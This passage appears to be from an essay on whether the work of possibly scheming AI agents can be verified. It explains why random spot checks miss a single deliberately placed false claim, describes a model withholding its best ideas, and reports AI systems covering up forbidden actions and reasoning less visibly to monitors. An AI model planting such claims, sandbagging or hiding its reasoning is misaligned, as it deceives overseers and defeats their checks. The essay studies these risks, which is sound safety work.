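Random checks are less likely to catch sabotage than honest error. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrong through honest error, and people check 100 at random. The sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one wrong claim, and finding it would prompt them to look for more. An agent that wants to mislead them needs only one well-placed false claim. The sample has a 10% chance of including that claim, and the agent can choose one whose error the reviewers wouldn't recognise even if they checked it.

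A low error rate in biology or materials science is therefore no evidence that an agent would be safe to use on its own successor. Strict checks do carry over to some extent. Lean rejects an invalid proof whatever its author's motives, though people still have to confirm what the theorem states. For this reason, Carlsmith is more hopeful about getting useful experiments and proofs from a scheming model than conceptual work, though he finds the whole idea frightening. A scheming model could also hold back its best ideas, and checking the work it hands over wouldn't reveal this.

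Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. In its August experiment, Anthropic caught agents cheating largely because they wrote down what they were doing, but this way of catching them may not keep working. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

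The record of predictive tools in science doesn't show that a general predictor would be honest. AlphaFold predicts the positions of atoms and has no model of the people who read its answers, while Scientist AI would have to understand people, including how they deceive each other. The case for Scientist AI's honesty depends on the mathematical argument that Bengio's group published in July 2026, and on whether a real system can meet its assumptions.
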